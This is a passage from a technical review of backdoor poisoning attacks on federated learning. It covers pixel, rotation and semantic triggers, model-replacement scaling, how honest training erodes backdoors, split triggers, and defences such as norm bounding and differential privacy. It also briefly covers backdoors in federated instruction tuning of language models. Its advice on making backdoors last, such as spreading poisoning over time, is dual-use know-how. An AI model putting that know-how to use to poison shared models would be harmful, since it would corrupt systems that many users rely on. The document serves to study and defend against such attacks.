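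| Round | Weight on the corner pixel | Probability that the triggered 7 is a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.77 | 23% |
| 30 | 2.48 | 37% |
| 40 | 3.04 | 51% |
| 50 | 3.48 | 62% |

The classifier's answer changes at about round 40, and the attacker has not scaled anything. Accuracy on clean digits stays the same throughout. (A server that took the median of the 24 updates would leave this weight at 0, since 23 of them do not change it.)

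The backdoor grows more slowly as the model learns it. The weight rises by 0.095 in the first round but by less than 0.04 in round 50, and the probability takes until round 200 to reach 94%. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes the same slowdown in language models, where the loss on triggered inputs is tiny once a model has learned the trigger, and the malicious part of the update shrinks towards zero. Poisoned updates then look much like honest ones.

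Theory for non-federated training supports the central point. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear classifier if its trigger uses a direction in which the clean data never vary, such as an unused pixel. The example must exceed a certain strength, which depends on how heavily training penalises large weights. A pixel can't get brighter than white, so a single-pixel trigger may need to appear in several poisoned examples instead. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) extends this to directions in which the clean data vary slightly. In its linear models, the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least.

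Naseri and colleagues measured an 88% success rate on EMNIST, but the attack they describe uses model replacement, so the result does not test this slow route.

### What changes when honest clients hold rotated digits?

Now let $x$ be 1 if a digit lies on its side and 0 if it is upright. The attacker labels sideways digits as 0. Some honest clients also have sideways digits, with correct labels. Let $q$ be the fraction of honest images that are sideways digits other than 0. Each of these has $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so its gradient lowers $a$:

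$$a_{t+1} = a_t + h\Big[\,p\,\big(1-\sigma(s+a_t)\big) \;-\; (1-p)\,q\,\sigma(s+a_t)\Big]$$

The first term is the attacker's pull, which weakens as the model learns the backdoor. The second is the honest pull, which grows stronger as the model makes more mistakes on honest sideways digits. The weight settles where the two are equal, and the probability at that point is:

$$P^* = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

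This is the attacker's share of all the sideways digits in the average. The backdoor changes the answer only if the attacker contributes more sideways digits than all the honest clients together. With one attacker among 24 equal clients, the threshold is $q = 1/23$, meaning about 4.3% of honest images are sideways digits.

The table shows the probability that a sideways 7 gets the attacker's label, starting from the same 4.7%. The first row, with no honest counter-examples, also gives the result for the corner pixel.

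| Honest images that are sideways | 1 attacker in 24, round 50 | 1 in 24, eventually | 3 in 24, eventually | 1 in 100, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 56% | 81% | 93% | 50% |
| 10% | 28% | 30% | 59% | 9% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 4% |

A few sideways digits in honest clients' data hardly affect the first 50 rounds, but they limit how well the attack can eventually work. If a quarter of honest images are sideways, as in a version of Rotated MNIST with four orientations, a lone attacker fails. The number of attackers matters just as much. When 10% of honest images are sideways, going from one attacker to three raises the final probability of the attacker's label from 30% to 59%, which is enough to change the model's prediction.

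Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested honest counter-examples on real networks. Their attacker mislabelled unusual inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes or 7s from old Swedish church records. In different runs, the attacker held all, half or a tenth of these examples, and honest clients held the rest with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients held more, and Wang and colleagues concluded that honest training "erases" the backdoor. With an even split, the attack stayed fairly strong, although a simple count of examples would predict a tie. In the toy model, the result depends on the attacker's share of each round, which may explain this. An attacker can concentrate its examples in one client, while the honest examples are spread across many clients who take part only occasionally.

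### Where the toy model is too simple

The toy model has one parameter that only the trigger uses. Convolutional networks, however, share some weights across the whole image, so honest clients change some of the parameters that hold a pixel backdoor. The strokes of a sideways digit cross the same pixels as those of an upright one, and probably no parameter responds to orientation alone. Training on upright digits could therefore damage a rotation backdoor even if no honest client has trained on a sideways digit. This suggests that rotation backdoors should fade faster than pixel backdoors, but the toy model can't predict how much faster.

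The stroke evidence $s$ was also fixed, but honest training keeps improving it. Suppose the evidence that the 7 is not a 0 gets stronger, and $s$ falls from −3 to −5. The pixel weight of 3.48 from round 50 then gives a probability of only 18%, even though the weight hasn't changed.

Weight decay, a common training setting, removes the backdoor more directly because it shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, including those with a gradient of zero. Backdoor experiments typically use a decay coefficient of 0.0005. With 25 local steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each client then shrinks the pixel weight by about 0.125% per round. If the attacker leaves after round 50, the weight drops back below 3 in about 120 rounds, and the model again classifies the triggered 7 as a 7. If the attacker stays, the weight stops growing at about 5.6, which gives the attacker's label a 93% probability.

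Decay therefore makes frequent participation important even for a pixel trigger. An attacker who participates in one round in ten raises the probability to only about 58%. At one round in twenty, the probability settles near 38% and the backdoor never works. These thresholds depend heavily on the chosen numbers. Wang and colleagues found that less frequent attacks took longer but still gradually inserted the backdoor if training went on long enough.

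### How later honest training erodes a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a single weight to explain why a model forgets a backdoor. The attacker moves the weight to a value that produces the backdoor, then leaves the training. If honest clients also use that weight for the main task, any later update may move it back, so the backdoor becomes less likely to remain with every round. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on one task overwrites what it learned for another.

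In text models, a rare trigger sentence closely resembles the unused pixel. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and of these a client updates only the ones for words in its own text. Honest clients therefore rarely change the parameters for the trigger sentence. Backdoor accuracy dropped soon after an attack in their image models, but not in the word-prediction model.

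Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, treat forgetting as a contest between two groups of clients. If a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious and trains with $\beta$ times the honest learning rate, and the two groups' gradients are equally strong and point in opposite directions, the attackers prevail when:

$$\alpha\beta > 1-\alpha$$

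When 10% of clients are malicious, $\beta$ must exceed 9 for the poisoned updates to outweigh the honest ones. This threshold doesn't apply to the corner-pixel trigger, because honest clients have no gradient at that pixel. For other triggers, honest clients can counteract the poisoned updates more strongly by learning faster.

Lachnit and Karame tested this with four recent attacks on CIFAR-10. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as how many rounds after the attack its success rate last exceeded 50%. When they raised the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the longest lifespan they could find for each attack fell by 87% to 100%. Such a large increase can harm the main task, but a rate of 0.2 kept main-task accuracy comparable and still weakened the backdoors considerably. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 had a smaller effect while the attackers were active, but it shortened the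 longest lifespans by 62% to 100%. That fits the toy model, in which decay matters most after the attacker leaves.

These results also cast doubt on some claims that backdoors last. In the original experiments for one of the four attacks, the backdoor lasted partly because the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began, so they were barely learning. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although main-task accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

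### One late injection or poisoning in every round

A successful model replacement installs the whole backdoor at once, while unscaled poisoning builds it up and then maintains it. Suppose an attacker in the toy model sends one scaled update and then leaves. Raising the trigger weight from 0 to 5 requires a change of 120 in that entry of the update, and the model immediately gives the triggered 7 an 88% probability of being a 0.

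Only weight decay weakens the corner-pixel backdoor, and the weight takes about 400 rounds to fall below 3. Honest clients start correcting the sideways-digit backdoor in the next round. Even without weight decay, that backdoor stops working after about 120 rounds if 1% of honest images are sideways, and after about 12 if 10% are. In the 10% case, the single injection works briefly, while unscaled poisoning in every round would never have raised the probability above 30%.

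How long a backdoor lasts depends on when it is injected, because the honest updates change during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. In the very early rounds, the combined honest update was large and overwrote the weights that held the backdoor. Backdoors injected after round 1,000 tended to last a long time, because by then the honest updates mostly cancelled out. The same cancellation makes model replacement accurate near convergence.

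Backdoors in real networks don't always fade steadily. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate fell soon after the injection and then rose again without further attacks. They think the first honest updates moved the shared model out of a small region where the backdoor worked, and later training moved it into another. The toy model can't reproduce this recovery because its single weight only shrinks. It also predicts that a stronger backdoor always takes longer to disappear, but *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that poisoning in every round produced stronger backdoors that faded faster than those from occasional, gradual poisoning.

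### Why boosting needs repeated participation

Bhagoji and colleagues also enlarge the malicious update, but their aim is to make the model misclassify a chosen image, for example a sandal as a sneaker. In the basic attack, the malicious client trains only on that image and then multiplies the resulting update by the number of clients, which they call explicit boosting. A refined version also trains on ordinary data and boosts only the malicious part of the update.

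Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe this boosting as raising the learning rate on the backdoor examples. The two are equivalent for a single gradient step, because multiplying the learning rate by ten also multiplies the update by ten. Over several steps they differ, because a high learning rate changes where the client computes its next gradient, while boosting enlarges the finished update. The criticism applies to both. A large change made for one image also disturbs parameters that honest clients need. Their loss rises, their gradients grow, and their updates in the next round move those parameters back, so the attacker must return each time to restore the backdoor.

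Bagdasaryan and colleagues recommend that the attacker train with a lower learning rate. This keeps the backdoored model close to the current shared model and accurate on ordinary data, so honest clients have less to correct. The attacker scales up the update only after this training, so that the backdoor survives averaging.

In the ten-client experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, the model became highly confident in the wrong label after three rounds. The attacker took part in every round, so we can't tell from these experiments how long the effect would last once the attacker stopped. Very high malicious learning rates can destroy the backdoor. In some of the experiments of Lachnit and Karame, they made the shared model diverge until it was guessing at random, so it failed at the main task too.

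## How often do these backdoors survive plain federated averaging?

Most published attacks succeed against plain federated averaging, in which the server takes the ordinary mean of the updates and has no defense. Their success rates range from about 30% to almost 100%, though one well-known attempt failed completely. Much of this variation comes from the attacker's share of the average and whether the attacker scales up the malicious updates. The measured rate also depends on whether researchers test the backdoor during the attack or some time after it.

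### One attacker and one pixel

Naseri and colleagues tested their white corner pixel with 2,400 simulated clients, each holding 100 EMNIST digits. In each of 300 rounds the server sampled 24 clients, and one of the 24 was always malicious. By the end, the attack succeeded on about 88% of triggered digits, averaged over five runs.

They define this rate as the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies, which leaves unclear how they counted images of 0, the attacker's target label. If those images stayed in the total but could not count as successes, the rate could not exceed about 90%. The same paper reports rates of 97% and 98%, so they must have either left the 0s out or counted them as successes. The choice makes little difference here, because even if the 0s counted as successes, a reported 88% would mean that about 87% of the other digits were misclassified as 0.

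In their study of backdoor mitigation, Wu and colleagues achieved an even higher success rate with a one-pixel trigger. Ten clients, one of them malicious, took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 9s with the pixel as 1s, and multiplied its update by a factor between 1 and 10. The backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered 9s, while accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.5%. Patterns of three, five, seven and nine pixels had success rates between 99.8% and 100%, so enlarging the trigger made practically no difference.

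A single-pixel trigger also worked on Fashion-MNIST, where the attacker tried to make the model classify ankle boots as each of the other nine classes in turn. The attack success rate was between 99.4% and 99.9% for all nine, although the model classified only 86% to 89% of ordinary images correctly.

These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Wu and colleagues wanted a working backdoor to test their method of pruning the finished model, and they say they simplified the training rules partly to "make sure the attack is successful". A lone attacker among ten clients also has more than twice the weight it would have among 24, even before scaling its update.

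The backdoor took hold in fewer rounds when clients held three digit classes each instead of seven, although it eventually worked about equally well in both cases. Wu and colleagues expect clients with a single class to be even easier to attack, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that only about three in ten clients hold any 9s when each has three classes, compared with about seven in ten when each has seven. Fewer honest updates in each round would then train the model to recognise a 9, so the pixel would have weaker evidence from the strokes to outweigh.

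### More attackers, but lower success

Naseri and colleagues also tested larger groups of attackers. They divided EMNIST among 100 clients with 2,400 images each, and all 100 took part in each of 300 rounds. With the white-pixel trigger, backdoor accuracy was 67% for 10 attackers, 97% for 30, and about 98% for 50.

Ten attackers in 100 did worse than one in 24, which is odd because they had more than twice the share of the average. The same thing happened in an experiment where the attacker labelled red cars as cats and 100 clients each held 500 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. One attacker among ten sampled clients reached about 90% after 300 rounds. When all 100 clients took part and ten were malicious, the attackers also had a tenth of the average but reached only 58%. Even 50 attackers reached only about 85%.

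Scaling the attacker's update would explain this. Naseri and colleagues introduce their attack with the model-replacement formula, which would multiply a lone attacker's update by 24 on EMNIST and by 10 on CIFAR-10. But in the experiment they describe, the attacker just trains the model on its own data and sends it back, and they mention no scaling factor.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that the lone attackers scaled their updates. The experiment copies the set-up of Sun and colleagues, which Naseri and colleagues describe as using model replacement. Limiting the length of updates sharply weakened the attack but hardly affected the main task, as expected if the malicious updates were much longer than the honest ones. And without scaling, it is hard to see why an attacker who supplies a tenth of the average should do better than attackers who supply half of it.

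The large groups of attackers, however, probably did not scale their updates. With 100 equal clients, the formula multiplies each malicious update by 100. If 90 attackers all used it, the shared model would move 90 times as far as they intended, which would almost certainly ruin it. But main-task accuracy with 90 attackers was still about 88% on EMNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10.

So the rates of 88% and 90% probably come from scaled updates sent in every round, and the rates of 67% and 58% from unscaled updates that made up a tenth of the average. Other differences may also contribute. The EMNIST clients had 24 times as much data in the second set-up, and its ten attackers may have had to split the images of red cars that a single attacker had in the first.

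These attacks were hard to detect from main-task accuracy. On EMNIST, accuracy was 98% with ten attackers and 96% with 30, by which point the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered image.

### Semantic and pixel triggers compared

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 with the same network and server. The server sampled ten of the 100 clients at random each round, and the attacker scaled its update by 100.

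In the single-injection test, one attacker took part in one round, with five honest rounds before it and 95 after. The attack's success rate on green cars, striped cars and cars in front of striped walls immediately rose to almost 100%, then gradually declined. Main-task accuracy did not change. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest updates overwrite the green-car backdoor more easily because green cars look more like the honest clients' images. Without scaling, a single poisoned update introduced none of the backdoors.

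In the repeated test, the server sampled malicious clients at random over 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the success rate over all of them. An attacker with 1% of the clients who scaled its updates did as well as one with 20% who only poisoned the data. One client in 100 takes part about ten times in 100 rounds, while 20 clients send about 200 updates between them. Scaling therefore saved the attacker about 190 malicious updates. (In the word-prediction task the saving was larger, but its size is uncertain. The introduction says data poisoning needed 400 clients, while the results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000.)

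With scaling, the pixel pattern gave similar results to the car features. Unscaled poisoning did not work at all for the pixel pattern, but it did work for car features given enough clients.

This is weaker evidence of a difference between the triggers than it seems, because the attacker used four times as many backdoor images per batch for the cars as for the pattern. The car backdoor also only had to work on altered copies of three photographs, while the pattern had to work on images of every class.

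Wearable triggers can succeed without attackers scaling up their model updates. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) trained a classifier to recognise hair colour in celebrity portraits, using ten clients with 1,000 images each. Two malicious clients used an AI image editor to add masks or sunglasses to 300 of their portraits, kept the unedited versions with the correct labels, and trained in the usual way. After 200 rounds, attack success ranged from 84.7% to 99.9%, depending on the accessory, its colour and the attacker's label.

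White accessories consistently worked better than black ones, by six or seven points, when the attacker wanted black hair classified as blond, and black accessories worked better by four to nine points when the attacker wanted blond hair classified as black. A likely reason is that a white mask already adds some light colour around the face, so the model has less to learn. The image editor might also leave faint traces that act as a second trigger, since only the triggered pictures went through it, but traces alone would not explain why the better colour changes with the attacker's label.

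### More attackers or a split trigger?

An attacker who controls several clients can give each one the whole trigger or a different piece of it. The second method, called a distributed backdoor attack, has a reputation for producing stronger and longer-lasting backdoors. Lian and colleagues argue that this reputation is based on an unfair comparison. The original study compared four malicious clients that each had a piece of the trigger with one that had the whole trigger, so the split attack also sent more poisoned updates. None of the nineteen studies in Lian and colleagues' catalogue compares a split trigger with the same malicious clients using the whole one.

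They ran that comparison themselves in 2026, using 875 training runs, with 510 in the main experiment and 365 added later. One hundred clients held uneven mixtures of classes, and the server sampled ten per round. Each run began from a model that honest clients had already trained. The trigger was four bars, each one pixel high, close together in the top-left corner. It covered 16 pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10. The malicious clients labelled triggered images as class 2 and did not scale their updates.

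Three of their arrangements matter most here:

- one attacker with the complete trigger
- four attackers, each with the complete trigger
- four attackers, each with one of the four bars.

The compared runs used the same clients, data and sampling order. For 200 rounds, the server sampled malicious clients like any others, so a lone attacker took part in about 20 rounds, and four attackers sent about 80 updates in total. Then the attackers left, and honest clients trained for another 100 rounds. The table gives average attack success over five repeats, both at the end of the 200 rounds and after the 100 honest ones.

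| Data and network | One attacker | Four attackers | Four attackers, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7%, then 81.6% | 99.3%, then 97.5% | 100%, then 100% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5%, then 18.4% | 92.0%, then 67.3% | 36.0%, then 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9%, then 62.3% | 97.8%, then 96.1% | 99.4%, then 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9%, then 19.0% | 94.4%, then 79.3% | 40.6%, then 25.3% |
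| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5%, then 17.2% | 87.0%, then 53.2% | 86.4%, then 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3%, then 23.7% | 81.1%, then 60.8% | 75.4%, then 44.3% |

Adding attackers raised attack success in every repeat of every comparison, and the average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points across comparisons. The smallest gain was on MNIST with the fully connected network, where a single attacker already did well. The largest was on Fashion-MNIST, with 14 attackers instead of four.

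Splitting the trigger mattered much less. Wherever the split and complete triggers had the same tuning, splitting changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The split trigger did far worse on the two small convolutional networks, but Lian and colleagues had chosen how long malicious clients train by testing the complete trigger, and two passes over the data were too few for the split one. With six passes each, the split trigger matched or slightly beat the complete one.

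The split trigger's gains came from moving its bars apart. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it was 9.6 points behind the complete trigger when the bars were close together and 16.6 points ahead when they were in the four corners of the image.

Models that learned from separate bars usually also responded to one bar alone. At the median, their best single bar worked about 86% as well as all four together, compared with 19% for models that learned the complete trigger. This matters for the single-pixel trigger because it shows that an attack without scaling can teach a model to respond to a fragment of a few pixels, even if the attack also uses other fragments.

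Lian and colleagues also repeated the original style of attack on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, one attacker that had injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers that had injected it once each. The attacker evidently benefits from sending more malicious updates, but it matters little how many clients send them.

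The comparison between one attacker and four somewhat favours the four. The researchers chose the length of malicious training so that four attackers would reach 90% in a trial run, and never adjusted it for a lone attacker, who might have done better with more training. On CIFAR-10, the four attackers didn't reach 90% with any length tried, so the researchers used the longest. The levels in the table therefore partly reflect the choice of training length. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it was the same in all five repeats, though five is a small number.

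### What remains after the attack stops?

Success during an attack is weak evidence of how long the backdoor will last, because the attacker may be renewing it in almost every round. Twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no period of honest training after the last malicious update. In one of the other seven, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack to last, and it still worked on 99.5% of MNIST images, 79.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 57.8% of traffic signs after 120 rounds of honest training.

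In Lian and colleagues' experiments, how well the backdoor survived depended heavily on the network. With four attackers and the complete trigger, the fully connected networks kept about 98% of their attack success rate through 100 honest rounds. The convolutional networks kept 84% on Fashion-MNIST and 73% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 kept 75% and ResNet-18 kept 61%.

We would expect this pattern if pixel triggers survive because honest clients rarely change the weights for a dark corner, since only the fully connected networks keep those weights separate from the start. Lian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the networks also differ in other ways.

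A lone attacker's backdoor started weaker and usually faded faster. On ResNet-18, its success rate fell from 51.5% to 17.2%. It started weaker partly because a client that takes part in one round in ten has, on average, been absent for nine rounds when the attack period ends, so the backdoor has already begun to fade by the first measurement.

Lian and colleagues also packed the same expected number of malicious updates into 20 rounds, with every attacker present in each. This produced stronger backdoors that faded faster:

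| Four attackers, complete trigger | At the end of the attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, over 200 rounds | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional, over 20 rounds | 95.8% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, over 200 rounds | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, over 20 rounds | 92.0% | 32.0% |

*STAIN-FL* found the same trade-off. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor would therefore do better to spread the poisoning out, and a study that measures success only during a short, intense attack will overestimate how much of the backdoor remains later. The longer schedule also gave the model 180 more rounds of training before the attackers left. By then the honest updates were probably smaller, which would have helped the backdoor last.

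The evidence for semantic triggers is much more limited. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed their three car backdoors for 95 rounds after a single injection, and all of them weakened. For word prediction, they deliberately included a poor backdoor, triggered by the common phrase "like driving", and it stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Naseri and colleagues kept an attacker in every round, so their 90% result for red cars does not show how long the backdoor would last without one.

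### No federated test of a rotated trigger

No published federated experiment appears to use a rotated digit or photograph as the trigger. Federated studies do use rotated images, but to represent differences between honest clients. In Zhang and colleagues' work on clustering clients, the digits that represent a backdoor are unrotated and green. The shade varies slightly with the digit, so a model can learn to go by the shade and ignore the strokes. Lian and colleagues used only pixel patches and list semantic triggers among the cases that still need testing.

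Any success rate for a rotated-digit trigger under federated averaging is an inference. The closest measurements come from ordinary, non-federated training in *Just Rotate it*, where Wu and colleagues found that a quarter-turn usually succeeded once the attacker supplied 1% to 3% of the training images. If one of 24 equal clients rotates half its images, those make up about 2% of the images in a round, which is within that range. Sideways digits would therefore probably work as a trigger while the attacker takes part in every round, provided that honest clients have only upright digits.

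How well the backdoor would work is harder to predict, because averaging would dilute it. Red cars may be a better guide than a white pixel, because the model must also recognise them from a feature that spans many pixels. If so, ten attackers among 100 clients who don't scale their updates would come closer to the 58% for red cars than to the 67% for the white pixel. This comparison is loose, since photographs of cars vary far more than handwritten digits.

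The backdoor would probably also fade faster than one triggered by a corner patch. A lone attacker who does not scale up their model update should mostly fail if many honest clients have sideways digits in their data.

### The results side by side

In the table, "sampled from" means only some clients took part in each round. The figures for Lian and colleagues cover all six combinations of data and network in the 200-round attack.

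| Source | Trigger and data | Malicious clients | Rounds with attack | Scaled? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseri and colleagues | White pixel, EMNIST | 1 of 24, sampled from 2,400 | 300 | Probably | 88% |
| Naseri and colleagues | White pixel, EMNIST | 10, 30 or 50 of 100 | 300 | Probably not | 67%, 97% or 98% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Red cars, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10, sampled from 100 | 300 | Probably | 90% |
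| Naseri and colleagues | Red cars, CIFAR-10 | 10 or 50 of 100 | 300 | Probably not | 58% or 85% |
| Wu and colleagues | One pixel, MNIST | 1 of 10 | All | Yes, by up to 10 | 99.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | One pixel, Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 10 | All | Yes, by up to 10 | 99.4–99.9% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Three car features, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10, sampled from 100 | 1 | Yes, by 100 | Almost 100%, then falling |
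| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Pixel pattern, CIFAR-10 | Some of 10, sampled from 100 | Up to 100 | No | 10%, the same as no backdoor |
| Herath and colleagues | Masks and sunglasses, portraits | 2 of 10 | 200 | Apparently not | 85–99.9% |
| Lian and colleagues | Corner bars, three datasets | 1 of 100, with 10 sampled | About 20 of 200 | No | 30–87%, later 17–82% |
| Lian and colleagues | Corner bars, three datasets | 4 of 100, with 10 sampled | About 70 of 200 | No | 81–99%, later 53–98% |

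The most striking disagreement concerns unscaled pixel patterns on CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that they failed completely, while Lian and colleagues found that a lone unscaled attacker reached about 50%. Each client's update counted ten times as much in the Lian study, which averaged the ten sampled updates, as in the Bagdasaryan study, which divided their sum by 100.

If a lone attacker takes part in one round in ten, its shares of the average add up to 2 over 200 rounds on the first server, but only 0.1 over 100 rounds on the second. Scaling the attacker's updates by 100 raises the second total to 10, which helps explain why the same backdoor then worked. Both experiments had 100 clients and sampled ten per round, so a reader could not infer this difference from the number of attackers alone.

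The attackers' total weight doesn't fully explain how well a backdoor survives. By the same count, ten attackers among the 100 EMNIST clients of Naseri and colleagues had a total weight of 30 and reached 67%, while four attackers in the MNIST experiments of Lian and colleagues had a total weight of only 8 and reached at least 92%. Those four used a 16-pixel trigger instead of a single pixel and attacked a model that was already trained. Honest clients in the MNIST experiments also took only about 19 training steps per round, compared with 600 in the EMNIST ones. Any of these differences could have helped the attack, and no experiment separates them.

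The type of trigger explains little of the variation in success rates. With scaled updates, single-pixel and car-feature triggers both succeeded close to 100% of the time. Without scaling, and with ten of 100 clients malicious, the white pixel succeeded 67% of the time and red cars 58%, but the two experiments used different images and networks.

Most of these rates are probably higher than an attacker could expect in a real system. Several researchers needed a working backdoor before they could test a defence, so they put an attacker in every round or tuned the attack until it succeeded. *BackFed (2025)*, a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, also found that coding errors had inflated some published results. In the small simulations, a single malicious client supplies a tenth of every average. If a server samples 1,000 phones from a population of millions, an unscaled malicious update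 makes up a thousandth of the average, and the same phone may never take part again.

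## How much do limits on update size and added noise help?

Model replacement works because plain averaging puts no limit on how long an update can be. Norm bounding adds one. The length of an update, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before averaging, the server shrinks any update longer than a chosen bound $M$:

$$\tilde u_k = \frac{u_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert u_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

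Updates shorter than $M$ pass through unchanged. Longer ones keep their direction but end up with length $M$.

Suppose one of 24 equally weighted clients is an attacker who trains a backdoored model 2 units away from the shared model, then multiplies the update by 24 to offset the averaging. The update has length 48 and, without a limit, would move the shared model the full 2 units. If the server limits updates to length 3, it divides this one by 16, so the attacker adds at most 3/24, or 0.125 units, to the average.

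### One injection or many rounds

In the toy model of the corner pixel, a single scaled update raised the trigger weight from 0 to 5. If the server cuts that update to length 3, the weight rises to only 0.125, and the probability that a triggered 7 is read as a 0 goes from 4.7% to 5.3%. *RoFL* (2021) reports a similar result in experiments on real networks. One client could inject a backdoor in one round by scaling its update by 30 or 100, depending on the dataset, but a suitable norm bound prevented this for every attack strategy tested.

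An attacker who takes part in every round can cover the same 2 units in 16 rounds, as long as honest training does not undo the progress between rounds. In the toy model, a bound of 3 has no effect on an attacker who never scales, because the unscaled update has a length of at most 2.3. That attacker still flips the model's answer at about round 40. Real networks are less favourable to the attacker, because a backdoor involves many parameters that must share the permitted length. If the bound slows the attacker enough, honest updates may undo each contribution before the next one arrives.

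### The original experiment

Sun and colleagues argued for norm bounding using an EMNIST simulation in which the server sampled 30 of 3,383 writers per round. Their attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by chosen writers as 1s and did not need to change how it classified anyone else's 7s, so the trigger was in effect a style of handwriting rather than a pixel. Unlike earlier studies, the simulation allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled 7s by the chosen writers.

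Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the attackers' share of all clients, and it declined once that share fell below 1%. The paired runs by Lian and colleagues support this, since adding attackers always helped the attack. The attack was also less successful with 50 target writers than with 10, because the model had to misclassify more varied handwriting and honest clients had more examples with which to correct it.

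Sun and colleagues also compared attackers who appear on a fixed schedule with attackers whom the server samples at random, keeping the average number equal. The fixed schedule was only slightly more effective. This gives some support to the many experiments that place one attacker in every round, provided the reader converts that rate into the share of all clients that attackers would need to control.

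To test norm bounding, they put an attacker in every round and assumed that the attacker knew the bound and trained to stay within it. They tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the tightest bound rarely touched them. A bound of 3 stopped most of the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, while a bound of 5 did not stop it. (Their printed formula adds up the shortened updates without dividing by the number of clients. They evidently did divide, because they equate a bound of 3 with 0.1 before scaling, which is 3/30.)

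The right bound depends on the model and the data, and Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing it. *RoFL* warns that a poorly chosen bound either lets the backdoor in or harms the main task. One option is to base the bound on the median length of the clients' updates, which a minority of dishonest clients cannot move far.

Norm bounding can in principle work alongside secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its update is within the norm bound. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

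### Adding a little noise

Sun and colleagues then kept the bound of 5, which had failed on its own, and added a small random number to every parameter. They call this "weak" differential privacy, and it weakened the backdoor further without much harm to the main task. The amount of noise is uncertain because their text gives 0.025 as its variance, but a figure label gives 0.025 as its standard deviation, which would make the noise about six times smaller.

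They don't explain why noise helps. Noise should have little effect on any single weight. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.025 per round add up to only about 0.25 after 100 rounds, because many of them cancel, while an attacker who pushes a weight up by 0.125 every round moves it by 12.5 in that time. Noise more likely helps because it disturbs every parameter at once. All the honest clients repair the damage to the main task, but only the attacker repairs the backdoor.

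Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested clipping and noise a year earlier and were much less optimistic. Their backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled 50 of 1,000 participants in a single round, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Sun and colleagues' lone attacker made up a similar share of each round, so the proportion of attackers doesn't explain the difference. The gap in size between honest and malicious updates may matter more, since on EMNIST it was wide enough to set a bound above the honest updates and below the malicious ones.

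### Central and local differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can affect a result. Private training is random, so the same data could produce many different models. Let $D$ be the data of all clients and $D'$ the same data with one client's part changed or removed. A training procedure $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible models:

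$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 3$, one client can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ less than twice as likely. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. The definition was designed for privacy, but it also applies to a malicious client. If the model is very unlikely to have a backdoor without that client, it must remain fairly unlikely to have one when the client takes part.

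In central differential privacy, clients send their true updates to a server they trust, which limits the length of each update, averages the updates and adds noise to the result. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so clients don't have to trust the server. In Naseri and colleagues' local version, the client limits the influence of each training image and adds noise at every training step. This protects single images, whereas the central version protects all of a client's data, so an $\varepsilon$ of 3 is a different guarantee in each.

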